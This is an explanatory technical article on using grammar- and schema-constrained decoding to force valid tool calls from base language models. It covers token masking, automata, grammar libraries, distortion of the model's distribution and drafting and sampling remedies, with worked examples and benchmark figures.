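# Grammar- and schema-constrained decoding in place of learned tool-call formats

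## What does a learned tool-call format do, and what does a base model lack without it?

Constrained decoding samples text from a language model while blocking, at every step, any continuation that would break a given grammar or schema. It is commonly used for tool calls, pieces of model output that name a tool and its arguments so that software can execute them, for example to run a search or open a file. Most models learn to write tool calls in training after their main training run. A model without that later training can still produce a correctly formatted tool call if a grammar blocks all other output. How much of the learned behaviour the grammar replaces depends on what that behaviour consists of.

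A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. During pretraining they save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a chat and call tools.

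Chat-trained models, like base models, just continue a sequence of tokens, which Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* calls the "critical insight". A chat template turns a list of messages into that sequence, usually with special control tokens to show where each speaker's turn begins. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they were trained from the same base model, and each would perform far worse with the other's markers.

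Pretraining and post-training are less distinct than these definitions suggest. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing trend of mixing agent-specific data into pretraining, so a recent "base" model may have been trained on many tool calls before post-training.

A harness is the program around the model. It writes the prompt, reads the output, runs any tool call it finds there and returns the result. The component that finds the call and turns it into something executable is the parser. In the worked example from Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a user asks for the temperature in Paris, and the harness ends up holding this JSON object (JSON is a plain-text notation for structured data):

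```json
{"name": "get_current_temperature",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

The user didn't mention France or Celsius. The model supplied the country, and it chose Celsius because an earlier instruction asked for the unit used locally. The model can only request a function call, so the harness runs the function, gets back 22, adds that to the transcript as a message from the tool, and calls the model again for an answer in plain English. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for commercial models, and adds that the tool descriptions go into the prompt "in a syntax the model has been trained on". So with a learned format, the model has been trained both to read tool descriptions in one particular notation and to write calls in another.

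Models share no common notation for tool calls. The *Tool Calling* page in the manual for vLLM, a popular program for serving open models, lists more than twenty parsers for different model families. Some families write JSON, some write a Python list of function calls, and Olmo 3 wraps Python-like calls in XML tags. Llama 3.2 emits no token to mark where a call starts or ends. A base model has probably seen plenty of JSON, Python and XML, but it hasn't been trained to use a particular one for tool calls or to recognize when to make a call.

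### The five jobs

A learned format does more than supply the brackets. It does five jobs:

1. opening a call at the right moment, instead of answering from memory or carrying on in prose;
2. naming a tool that exists;
3. writing well-formed arguments;
4. stopping after the call, so that the environment can supply the result;
5. declining to call when no tool fits, or ending the task when it is done.

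A post-trained model usually has little trouble stopping after a tool call, because it has learned to emit an end-of-message token. Stopping is harder for a base model, which is trained to continue documents, because a transcript of calls, results and messages is one continuous document. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that base checkpoints connected to a coding harness often kept writing the transcript and made up the tool's result or the user's next message. Unless the harness cuts this text off, the model continues from a result that no tool returned.

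Deciding whether to open a tool call or decline to make one takes judgement, and researchers have built tests specifically for this. *When2Call*, by Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), tests whether a model correctly chooses when to call a tool, when to ask the user a follow-up question and when to say that the available tools cannot answer. The best tool-calling models at the time still had significant room for improvement. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) sorts its tasks by how well models do without tools. Calls are usually unnecessary on the easy tasks, while models almost always fail the hard ones without a call.

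*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) takes the separation furthest. It runs each task with no tool, with a compulsory tool call, and with the choice left to the model. The difference between the first two scores measures how much the tool helps on that task, and the third run shows whether the model calls the tool when it helps. A harness that makes every call compulsory produces only the second score, so it can't measure how well the model decides when to call.

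The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, covers much of the same list. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes it as measuring whether a model picks the right tool, formats the call correctly, fills in accurate arguments and abstains when no tool is appropriate. That description omits stopping, probably because post-trained models seldom get it wrong.

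Post-training doesn't guarantee any of the five. vLLM warns that the smaller Llama models frequently fail to produce calls in the correct format, and that Llama 3 models sometimes write a list of values as a string. Developers use grammars even with well-trained models because a model that has learned a format still makes errors. OpenAI recommends always turning on strict mode, which makes calls follow the tool's schema.

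### What a grammar can guarantee

A grammar can fully guarantee one of the five jobs, naming a tool that exists. The grammar lists the names of the tools the harness offers, and the sampler blocks every token that would lead to any other name (the next section explains how it finds those tokens). The model can still choose the wrong tool. If the harness offers a weather tool and a calendar tool, for example, the model may respond to a question about rain by calling the calendar.

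For arguments, the guarantee covers only their form. A JSON schema describes which fields an object must have and what may go in each, and under constrained decoding the finished call will have the required fields with the right types. If the schema limits the unit to "celsius" or "fahrenheit", no third unit can appear. But the location is free text, and a grammar that accepts "Paris, France" also accepts "Paris, Texas". Output that satisfies the schema but is the wrong answer or action is called wrong-but-valid output. In vLLM's words, users get a parsable function call, "not a high-quality one".

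Opening is different in kind. The same manual sets out four settings for tool use, and they differ in who makes the decision to call:

| Setting | Who decides whether to call | What the grammar enforces |
|---|---|---|
| None | The operator: no calls | Nothing |
| Auto | The model | Nothing by default; the form of the arguments, if the operator marks a tool as strict and the parser supports it |
| Required | The operator: at least one call | Calls that fit the listed tools and their schemas |
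| Named function | The operator: this tool | Arguments that fit this tool's schema |

In every row, either the model's probabilities determine whether a call begins, or a person decided that in advance and the grammar only enforces the decision.

Declining to call a tool works the same way. A grammar that permits only calls makes declining impossible, and one that permits both calls and ordinary text leaves the choice to the model. Designers can partly avoid this problem by making the end of the task an action, with a "submit" command alongside the others. The grammar then ensures that the model spells the command correctly but doesn't control when the model issues it. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, saw some base models submit their work before changing any source files, and built their harness to reject the first such attempt.

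A grammar can only partly control when a model stops. If it allows exactly one call, the only legal continuation after the closing bracket is to end the turn, so the model can't go on to invent a tool result. But this requires someone to decide that one call per turn is correct. Where the grammar allows several calls in a row, as vLLM's "required" setting does, the model determines how many to make. A grammar also doesn't force the model to close an open string. Another character is nearly always legal inside quotation marks, so a model that rambles in a text field can hit the length limit with its call unfinished and unparsable.

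A grammar gives a base model a valid tool name, arguments of the right shape and some help with stopping. For everything else, the model relies on pretraining and any help from the prompt.

### Why test a model before post-training?

Post-training the model and then testing it is an obvious response, and the right order for a finished product, but developers have two reasons to want answers sooner.

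Post-training a coding agent takes a lot of computing power and engineering, and a laboratory has to choose a base checkpoint before it sees what the agent can do. Ordinary benchmarks are an unreliable guide to that choice. Yu and colleagues took ten pairs of base and post-trained models and compared the base models' scores on common coding tests with the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark is a set of real software issues that a model must fix so that the project's tests pass. The rank correlation was 0.830 for RepoBench, which tests code completion within a larger project, but −0.394 for HumanEval, which asks for short standalone functions. Ten models are too few to read much into the minus sign, but a test that ranks candidates no better than chance is of little use for choosing one. Qin and colleagues had similarly found in 2025 that six models whose base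 versions scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, spanned 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after instruction tuning.

The other reason is to track a capability during training. If a change in the data mixture is making the model a worse agent, developers want to know before they pay for the rest of the run. They could fine-tune every checkpoint in a standard way and test the results, but Qin and colleagues (2026) object that repeated fine-tuning costs money and changes the model being evaluated. The second objection seems weightier in principle, because the score then measures the fine-tuned model rather than the original checkpoint.

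In *APTBench*, Qin and colleagues held that running base models through whole agent tasks was not feasible, so they converted recorded agent runs into multiple-choice and completion questions. A year later, several of the same researchers did run base models through whole tasks, by adapting the harness and leaving the weights unchanged. Qin and colleagues followed nine checkpoints of one 30-billion-parameter model and measured separately whether the harness could read the model's turns and whether the model got the work done. Over the second stage of pretraining, which added question-and-answer and instruction-following data, the share of readable turns rose from 89% to 99%, but the model still fixed only about 10% of the issues. Over the third stage, which added agent transcripts and longer contexts, the share of readable turns had almost no room left to rise, while the share of fixed issues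 rose to 27%. Because format and competence improved at different stages, a test that measured only one of them would have misdated the model's progress.

Both of these studies measured ordinary work such as software repair, but the same reasoning applies to hazardous capabilities. Breaking into a computer network, for example, consists largely of running commands and reacting to their output. To find out when during training a model becomes able to do this, a developer needs the model to issue commands, and will not want to fine-tune every checkpoint first.

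### Two ways to get the measurement wrong

A test of an untuned checkpoint can miss a capability because of format failures, which are attempts that fail because the harness cannot parse the model's output. Yu and colleagues gave six base checkpoints the SWE-bench Verified tasks with no other help. Five fixed none of them, while the post-trained versions of those five fix between 39% and 81%. Post-training teaches more than format, so hidden ability doesn't explain the whole gap. But a score of zero could mean either that the model cannot fix the bugs or that it never produced a valid request to read the files.

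The error is also easy to miss in the logs. If the software between the model and the harness passes on an unreadable turn as an empty action, the harness treats the task as finished, and the run is logged as an ordinary failed attempt. Yu and colleagues made their software raise an error instead, so they could count formatting failures separately.

The opposite mistake is to credit the model with work the grammar did. Suppose a harness offers two tools, forces exactly one call per turn, and allows two values for the only argument. A model that picks at random will produce the right call one time in four. It will also seem to know when to call a tool and when to stop, because the harness fixes both. A score that accurately measures the model and grammar together may therefore be a poor measure of the model alone.

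Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a model's ability depends on the purpose of the test. A laboratory choosing between checkpoints can accept a grammar that raises all their scores equally, since the ranking stays the same. In a test for a hazardous capability, a score that is wrongly zero is more dangerous than one that is too high. Using a grammar in such a test isn't obviously cheating, because anyone who has the weights can use the same grammar.

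## How does constrained decoding force a valid tool call?

Constrained decoding leaves the model's weights alone and intervenes only when a program picks the next token. One step runs as follows:

1. The model reads the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
2. The grammar engine, a program that tracks how far the output has got through the grammar, works out which tokens could legally come next. The result is the token mask, a list that marks each token as allowed or blocked.
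3. The sampler sets the score of every blocked token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to one again.
4. The sampler picks a token according to the new probabilities.
5. The grammar engine advances its state to match the chosen token, and the next step begins.

Rescaling divides the model's probability for each allowed token, P(a), by the total probability of all the allowed tokens, F, known as the feasible mass. The token's new probability is therefore P(a)/F. Suppose a model assigns 60% to `The`, 30% to `{"` and 10% to `{`, and the grammar requires a JSON object. The mask blocks `The`, so F is 0.4, and rescaling raises `{"` to 75% and `{` to 25%.

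A token can seem valid but lead to a point where every next token is blocked. To prevent this, the mask must allow a token only if it leads to a state from which a complete valid output is still reachable, the exact condition given in *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025).

The processor can work out the mask of legal tokens while the graphics chip computes the model's scores. If the mask is ready first, the constraint adds almost no time. Drawing a token, checking it, and drawing again if it is illegal would be simpler but slow. Guidance's *llg go brrr*, a technical account of the grammar engine llguidance, explains that the model can't start its next step until the sampler finds a legal token, which in the worst case means trying the whole vocabulary.

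### States and stacks

The simplest way to track progress through a grammar is with a finite-state machine. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), the paper behind the Outlines library, defines one by five components: a finite set of states, an alphabet of characters, a transition function that takes a state and a character and returns the next state, a start state, and a set of accepting states in which the output may end.

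One example is a machine for decimal numbers with a toy vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, every token except `A` is legal. If the sampler picks `.2`, the number has its decimal point, so the machine moves to a state where only `42` and `1` are legal. If the sampler picks `1` instead, the number can still take a decimal point, so the same four tokens stay legal.

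A finite-state machine stores only its current state, which isn't enough for arbitrary JSON. Objects and lists can be nested to any depth, and every closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. A fixed number of states can't keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets.

A pushdown automaton solves this by adding a stack. The machine puts an item on the stack when it enters a nested structure and removes that item when it leaves, so the top item always shows what to close next. While finite-state machines correspond to regular expressions, pushdown automata correspond to context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to one another and to themselves.

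If the nesting has a maximum depth, a finite-state machine is enough, because it can have a separate copy of its states for each level. A weather tool with a city and a unit needs only one level. A schema that refers to itself, such as one for a comment whose replies are also comments, sets no maximum depth. NVIDIA's serving system Dynamo limits strict tool schemas to ten levels of objects below the root, according to the manual page *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)*. But Dynamo counts only the levels written out in the schema, so a recursive schema can pass the check and still allow output of any depth.

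### From a schema to a finished call

Take a weather tool with a required city and an optional unit. This schema describes its arguments:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "city": {"type": "string"},
   "unit": {"enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}},
 "required": ["city"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

A grammar engine first translates the schema into rules. llama.cpp's *GBNF Guide* describes one notation for them, used in a popular program for running open models. Each rule gives a name to a piece of text and sets out what the piece may consist of. Three rules are enough here, if the fields come in a fixed order and the output contains no optional spaces:

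```
root   ::= "{\"city\":" string unit? "}"
unit   ::= ",\"unit\":" ("\"celsius\"" | "\"fahrenheit\"")
string ::= "\"" [^"\\\x00-\x1F]* "\""
```

The question mark makes the unit optional. The last rule accepts any run of characters between quotation marks, apart from quotation marks, backslashes and control characters such as line breaks. (A full version would also accept escaped characters.) The machine built from these rules passes through the following states, with examples of the tokens a typical vocabulary might offer at each:

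| Output so far | What can follow | Allowed tokens | Blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `{"city":"` | `{`, `{"` | `The`, `[` |
| `{"city":"Par` | More text, or a closing quotation mark | `is`, `ma`, `"`, `"}` | A line break |
| `{"city":"Paris"` | A comma or a closing brace | `,`, `,"`, `}` | `]`, the end-of-turn token |
| `{"city":"Paris","unit":"` | One of two words | `c`, `cel`, `f` | `k`, `C` |
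| `{"city":"Paris","unit":"celsius"` | A closing brace | `}` only | Everything else |
| The complete object | Nothing | The end-of-turn token only | Everything else |

After the city, the model's probabilities determine whether the call includes a temperature unit. If the model writes a comma, it must then supply a unit, because no other field is allowed, even if its most likely next field was a country. After the unit, only the closing brace is legal, so rescaling raises the brace's probability to 1, even if the model gave it one chance in a million.

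Fixing the order of fields is a common simplification. If fields could come in any order, the machine would have to track which ones had already appeared, and n fields have 2ⁿ possible combinations. Dynamo has a setting that allows any order, but NVIDIA warns that it weakens the checks for missing and repeated fields.

Optional fields are also a problem because strict schemas must list every field as required. Dynamo would reject this weather schema if a developer marked the tool as strict. The usual workaround is to make the unit required but allow it to be null.

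### Many tools at once

The weather example has only one tool. *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents ToolDec, which handles many tools, and reports that it removed every syntax error in their tests. ToolDec automatically builds a finite-state machine from machine-readable documentation, which most web services already publish for programmers.

ToolDec builds a small machine with two parts for each argument. The first part accepts only the argument's name, and the second accepts any value of the right type. For the number of adults on a flight, the second part accepts digits followed by a comma. ToolDec then chains these machines together in order, adding paths that skip only the optional arguments. If an argument has fields of its own, ToolDec applies the same procedure to them.

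ToolDec lets the model choose between tools by arranging their names in a trie, a tree in which names that begin the same way share a branch. With tools called `get_weather`, `get_time` and `search`, the model first chooses between `get_` and `search`. If it chooses `get_`, it then chooses between `weather` and `time`. The end of each branch leads to the start of that tool's argument machine, so the model can write only that tool's arguments.

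Zhang and colleagues built machines for more than 16,000 tools in this way. Because the machine enforces the syntax, the prompt doesn't have to describe it, so they had another language model remove it from the tool descriptions. On one set of tasks, this cut the average tool description from 827 tokens to 397. The prompt still has to describe what each tool and argument is for.

### Characters and tokens

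Grammars describe characters, but models produce tokens, and the boundaries of the two often don't line up. In an example from Guidance, Llama's tokenizer splits a 39-byte JSON object into 12 tokens. One of them, `","`, ends a value, separates it from the next field and opens that field's name. A token may also contain only part of a character, since an emoji takes up several bytes and a tokenizer may split them. A grammar engine therefore tests a token by running its bytes through the automaton one at a time. In the weather example, the token `"}` is legal in the middle of the city name because the string may end there and the unit field is optional.

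The same text can also be split into tokens in more than one way. Many models mark the start of a tool call with a dedicated token, but they can also spell out the marker with ordinary tokens. *Tool Calling and Reasoning*, a page in the manual for XGrammar, another grammar engine, warns that its grammars accept both forms by default, while some parsers recognize only the dedicated token. Output that satisfies the grammar can therefore still be unreadable to the harness. For certain model families, XGrammar has a setting that requires the dedicated token.

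Testing every token at every step is slow, because vocabularies now often exceed 100,000 tokens. In *XGrammar*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that checking with an unoptimized pushdown automaton took about 66 milliseconds per generated token, compared with about 6 milliseconds for an 8-billion-parameter model to produce the token.

Libraries avoid this overhead in different ways. Before generation, Outlines finds the legal tokens for every state of its finite-state machine and stores them in an index. During generation, it only looks up the current state, which takes the same time on average regardless of vocabulary size.

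No index can cover every state of a pushdown automaton, because its stack can grow without limit. But Dong and colleagues noticed that the legality of most tokens depends only on the top of the stack, so XGrammar can check those tokens in advance. The exceptions are tokens that finish the current structure and continue into the one around it. For general JSON and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, only 1,134 tokens required checking the rest of the stack, and also checking what could follow each structure reduced that to 120. With all its optimizations, XGrammar took 0.018 milliseconds per token.

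Llguidance does most of its checking during generation, but avoids checking most tokens individually. It stores the vocabulary in a trie of bytes and walks the trie from the parser's current state. If the grammar allows only digits, for example, llguidance reaches the token `1`, finds that `e` can't follow, and discards `1e`, `1e1` and `1e2` together. This pruning saves little inside a string, where nearly every token is legal. For strings, llguidance sorts the tokens into groups beforehand and can allow a whole group at once.

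### What the libraries cover

No library supports everything a JSON schema can express. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tested several libraries on most of them, using a small instruction-tuned Llama model. A schema counted as covered if the library accepted it and the output satisfied it. The benchmark belongs to the Guidance project, and most of its authors worked at Microsoft, where llguidance was developed, so they had an interest in the outcome.

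The table gives coverage for two sets of schemas, one from function calls and one from the harder files on GitHub, along with the median time to prepare a function-call grammar. XGrammar's time comes from a separate run with different software.

| Library | Grammar class used for schemas | Function-call schemas covered | Hard schemas covered | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | Regular | 95% | 3% | 3.48 s |
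| llama.cpp | Context-free | 95% | 39% | 0.05 s |
| XGrammar | Context-free | 93% | 28% | 0.12 s |
| Guidance | Context-free | 96% | 41% | 0.01 s or less |
| No constraint | None | 90% | 13% | None |

For ordinary tool calls, the choice of library made little difference. The unconstrained model also did well, but it was instruction-tuned and had two worked examples in its prompt, so a base model might do much worse. The differences were large on the hard schemas. Outlines fell behind mainly because it timed out. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to prepare a grammar and another 40 to generate the output.

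Libraries also differ in how they fail. Geng and colleagues ran them on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar refused to compile a schema in only 3 categories, compared with 25 for Guidance, but it let through some output that the schema forbids in 38 categories, compared with 1 for Guidance. This second kind of failure is harder to notice than a refusal because the grammar appears to work, so anyone using constrained decoding to eliminate format failures should still check the finished calls against the schema.

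OpenAI's own system accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but every output it produced for those was valid. According to Guidance, OpenAI had switched to llguidance by May 2025, partly to support more schemas.

Constraints can speed up generation. On the function-call schemas, the unconstrained model took 15.4 milliseconds per token, llama.cpp's grammars and Outlines each took about 30, and Guidance took 6.4. Guidance saves time by adding text without running the model wherever the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the name of a required field.

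These figures date from early 2025, and both leading engines have changed since. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) address a problem specific to agents, whose requests may each offer a different set of tools. When they drew 100 tools at random for each request from a pool of 1,908, no complete grammar recurred, but about 80% of the pieces did. XGrammar-2 stores and reuses these pieces. It prepared tool-calling grammars in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the older version.

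The developers' own speed comparisons are harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues found that LLGuidance took about 250 microseconds per token on one tool-call format and over 1,000 on another. LLGuidance's documentation gives an average below 50 microseconds and reports that the original XGrammar sometimes needed minutes of preparation. Different workloads probably explain much of the gap in LLGuidance's per-token times, since Li and colleagues tested free text mixed with calls, while the documentation's figure is for JSON alone. These per-token times are all short compared with the milliseconds a model takes to generate each token, so coverage is a better reason to choose one engine over another.

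### Leaving text free until a call begins

A grammar that covers the whole output prevents the model from writing an explanation before the call. Structural tags solve this by applying the grammar to only part of the text. The developer gives the engine a list of trigger strings, each paired with a grammar. The model writes freely until its output matches a trigger. The engine then enforces the paired grammar until the call is complete, after which the model can write freely again.

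Li and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "OK, I will call a tool" and then an opening tag containing the name `get_weather`. The tag triggers the grammar for that tool's arguments, so the model must next write a JSON object that matches that grammar. The engine checks for all the triggers at once with an automaton that reads each character as it arrives.

The tool-choice settings described earlier for vLLM become different grammars under this scheme. In XGrammar, for example, "required" prevents the response from ending without a tool call. A separate setting limits the response to one call. Free text may come before that call, but nothing can follow it.

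Constrained decoding can also prevent tool calls. With the "none" setting, Dynamo can block the marker that opens a call. NVIDIA cautions that if the tool descriptions remain in the prompt, the answers may contain awkward phrasing or fragments of calls. By default, Dynamo removes the descriptions instead of blocking the marker.

Under "auto", the engine constrains a tool call only after the model writes the trigger tag. A post-trained model has learned to write its family's tag, but a base model may never produce it unless the prompt shows it how. If it writes the tag with a stray space, the engine treats the tag as ordinary text and doesn't constrain what follows. "Required" avoids this problem by forcing the tag.

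A correct trigger may have no effect if the software never applied the grammar. Dynamo turns structural tags on by default, but TensorRT-LLM, one of the engines it can run on, ignores them unless the operator also selects a grammar backend. Under "auto", Dynamo may also leave the output unconstrained when it can't build a tag for the parser and schema. In both cases the request goes through without an error, so a badly formed call may be the first sign that the grammar wasn't applied.

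## What does masking tokens do to a model's choices?

At each step, masking keeps the allowed tokens in the proportions the model gave them. But it can still greatly change the relative probabilities of whole outputs.

If a model writes without constraints and a program discards every output that breaks the grammar, the remaining outputs follow the conditional distribution and keep their relative probabilities. A grammar engine instead blocks invalid tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which produces the masked distribution. Both distributions contain only valid outputs, but an output that is common in one may be rare in the other.

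Suppose a model starts a call to tool A 60% of the time and to tool B 40% of the time. Without constraints, it would finish the call validly 10% of the time after choosing A and 90% of the time after choosing B.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model opens with this tool | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a valid ending after that | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a complete valid call | 0.06 | 0.36 |
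| Share of calls, conditional distribution | 14% | 86% |
| Share of calls, masked distribution | 60% | 40% |

The total probability of a valid call is 0.42, and the probability of a valid call that opens with A is 0.06, so A's share of the valid calls is 0.06/0.42, or about 14%. Under masking, the sampler picks A 60% of the time because both openings are legal. The mask then forces a valid ending, however unlikely it was.

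*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that, in the distribution conditioned on valid output, the probability of a next token *a* is proportional to P(*a*) × c(*a*). Here c(*a*), which the paper calls expected future grammaticality, is the chance that the model, writing freely after *a*, ends with a valid output. Masking replaces c with 1 if a valid ending is possible and 0 if it isn't, so a token that leads to a valid ending one time in a billion gets the same factor as one that always does. Computing c exactly is generally infeasible because it requires summing the model's probabilities over every possible continuation.

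Park and colleagues test a grammar that accepts 00000 and any five-digit binary string that starts with 1, which makes 17 strings. If a model picks digits at random, the distribution conditioned on the grammar gives 00000 a probability of 1/17. Masking gives it 1/2, because the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time and the grammar then allows only 00000. When they asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time without a grammar and 30% of the time with this one.

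The conditional distribution is clearly better there, because the dead end contradicts the prompt. With tool calls, whether it is better depends on why the endings after A are invalid. If the model tends to abandon calls to A because A doesn't suit the request, the low chance of a valid ending is evidence against A. But if the model often gets the notation for A's arguments wrong, conditioning penalizes A for errors that the grammar was meant to prevent. We would expect a base model to make such errors, so the masked 60% may be a better guide to which tool it favors.

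### Feasible mass and the projection tax

Masking divides each chosen token's probability by F, the feasible mass at that step, so a complete valid output with probability P under the model ends up with probability P/(F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ). Conditioning instead divides every valid output's probability by the same number, which is 0.42 in the two-tool example.

If every invalid call in that example breaks the grammar right after the tool's name, F is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Masking then multiplies the probability of A's valid calls by 10 and that of B's by 1.1, while conditioning multiplies both by 2.4. Masking therefore gives the biggest boost to the outputs on which the model was least likely to stay within the grammar.

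Masking and conditioning give the same distribution if the product of the feasible masses is the same for every valid output. A fixed opening such as `{"name":"` may have a tiny feasible mass, but every valid call begins with it, so it doesn't cause masking and conditioning to differ in which tools they favor.

Because F is never above 1, masking can't make a correct answer less likely if the grammar allows that answer. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning. But the gain from masking can be much smaller than the gain from conditioning. If B is the right tool, masking raises valid calls to B from 36% to 40% of all outputs, while conditioning would raise them to 86%.

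Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. Masking multiplies the probability of every allowed token by 1/F, where F is the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens, so the divergence from the model's own distribution at one step is log(1/F). With natural logarithms, that is 0.9 when F is 0.4 and 4.6 when F is 0.01. Masking is a projection because it moves the model's distribution to the one over the allowed tokens with the smallest divergence. Reddy and colleagues add up the divergences over all the steps and call the expected total the projection tax.

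Choosing the nearest distribution at each step doesn't give the nearest one overall. In the two-tool example, masking has a tax of 1.42, while the conditional distribution is only 0.87 from the model's own. The tax also includes fixed openings, which add a lot to it but don't affect the choice between tools. A high tax therefore shows that the grammar is heavily overriding the model, but not that the result is wrong.

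### Why a base model starts with low feasible mass

After a prompt that ends with "What's the weather in Paris?", a base model is likely to continue with an answer in prose, another question or the next line of a story. An opening brace gets a tiny share of the probability, so if the grammar requires one, feasible mass at that step will be very low. Feasible mass should rise once the object is open, because a base model was trained on plenty of JSON and can predict roughly how it continues.

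Instruction-tuned models can also start with low feasible mass. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put only the answer in a JSON object. Feasible mass was near zero for the first few tokens and never reached 0.53. The model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. It had to answer before it had worked anything out. Masking itself probably didn't cause the error, since every valid output starts with the same `{"answer":"` and conditioning would have left the model in much the same position.

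Feasible mass depends on the text so far as well as on the grammar, so a prompt can raise it. Describing the schema helps. Examples probably help a base model more, because after three questions each followed by a JSON call, another JSON call is the natural continuation. A model may not need a grammar for a format it knows well. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 70B wrote grammatical Python so reliably that they left the grammar out.

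A harness can also prefill the start of the model's turn with text for the model to continue. Where the grammar allows only one token, prefilling that token has the same effect as forcing it, because the model continues from the same text. A prefilled brace therefore supplies a token the model was unlikely to produce, but it doesn't make the model any better at choosing the next one. Examples in the prompt change the probabilities of everything that follows, including the tool's name and the arguments.

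### Drafting before constraining

Reddy and colleagues raise feasible mass by adding the model's own draft to its context. In their method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first answers without the grammar, the harness adds this draft to the prompt, and the model then writes the final output under the grammar. If there are several drafts, the harness can keep the output with the highest total log feasible mass.

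They tested six instruction-tuned models, from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems and one of formal logic. An output counted only if it was correct and valid. Average accuracy rose from 32.9% with ordinary constrained decoding to 43.5% with drafts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 1-billion-parameter model went from 15% to 39% and the 14-billion-parameter model from 86% to 95%. On MATH500, a harder set, drafting took 13% to 46% longer on the four models they timed.

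The gains are real, but feasible mass explains them less well than Reddy and colleagues suggest. Across sampled drafts, total log feasible mass did correlate with correctness, at 0.71. They also report that models with larger gains in feasible mass had larger gains in accuracy, but their own MATH500 figures show something closer to the opposite:

| Model | Feasible mass, without and with a draft | Accuracy, without and with a draft |
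|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.46 → 0.82 | 6.6% → 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 → 0.88 | 27.4% → 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.79 → 0.87 | 46.0% → 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 → 0.92 | 41.4% → 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.67 → 0.78 | 13.0% → 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.70 → 0.74 | 31.6% → 43.0% |

The two Llama models gained the most feasible mass and the least accuracy. A simpler explanation for the accuracy gains is that the draft contains the answer. On the four models for which Reddy and colleagues reported the breakdown, a correct draft led to a correct final output 73% to 84% of the time, and a wrong draft almost never did. Choosing among five drafts by majority vote also worked better than choosing by feasible mass, by 3 points on one model and 4 on another.

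None of these figures comes from a base model. A base model would probably start with lower feasible mass, so a draft could raise it more, but its drafts might also be worse.

### Sampling closer to the conditional distribution

Discarding invalid outputs and trying again, known as rejection sampling, gives the conditional distribution exactly. The average number of attempts is one divided by the chance of a valid output. That is 2.4 in the two-tool example, but 1,000 for a base model that writes a valid call one time in a thousand. Several methods are designed to produce the same distribution with less computation.

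Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from its own samples. It starts by treating c as 1 for every legal token, as masking does. After each sample, it lowers its estimates to account for the probability that the mask blocked along the way. In the two-tool example, if the first sample uses A, the grammar blocks 90% of the probability after A, so ASAp cuts its estimate of c for A from 1 to 0.1. The chance of A in the next sample falls from 60% to 13%. Once ASAp has also sampled B, the chance of A settles at the correct 14%.

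Real grammars have far more branches, and Park and colleagues prove only that ASAp eventually converges to the model's own distribution over grammatical outputs. They drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems, and on some problems the distribution had barely moved by the end. On one programming problem, ASAp found the correct solution 1,588 times and ordinary masking found it 12 times. On another, masking found it 363 times and ASAp 69 times. Overall, the two methods solved almost the same set of problems.

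Sequential Monte Carlo steering generates several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need for this by having a model continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Masking led to fragments such as "mortg" and "infl" because it allowed the model to start a longer word, then blocked the tokens that would have taken it past five letters.

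The version that Loula and colleagues use repeats three steps:

1. Extend each particle by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by the feasible mass at that step.
3. If the weights have become too uneven, resample the particles, so that heavy ones tend to be copied and light ones dropped.

With ten particles in the two-tool example, about six start with A and four with B. After the next step, each A particle has a weight of 0.1 and each B particle has a weight of 0.9. The weights total 0.6 for A and 3.6 for B, so A's share is 14%.

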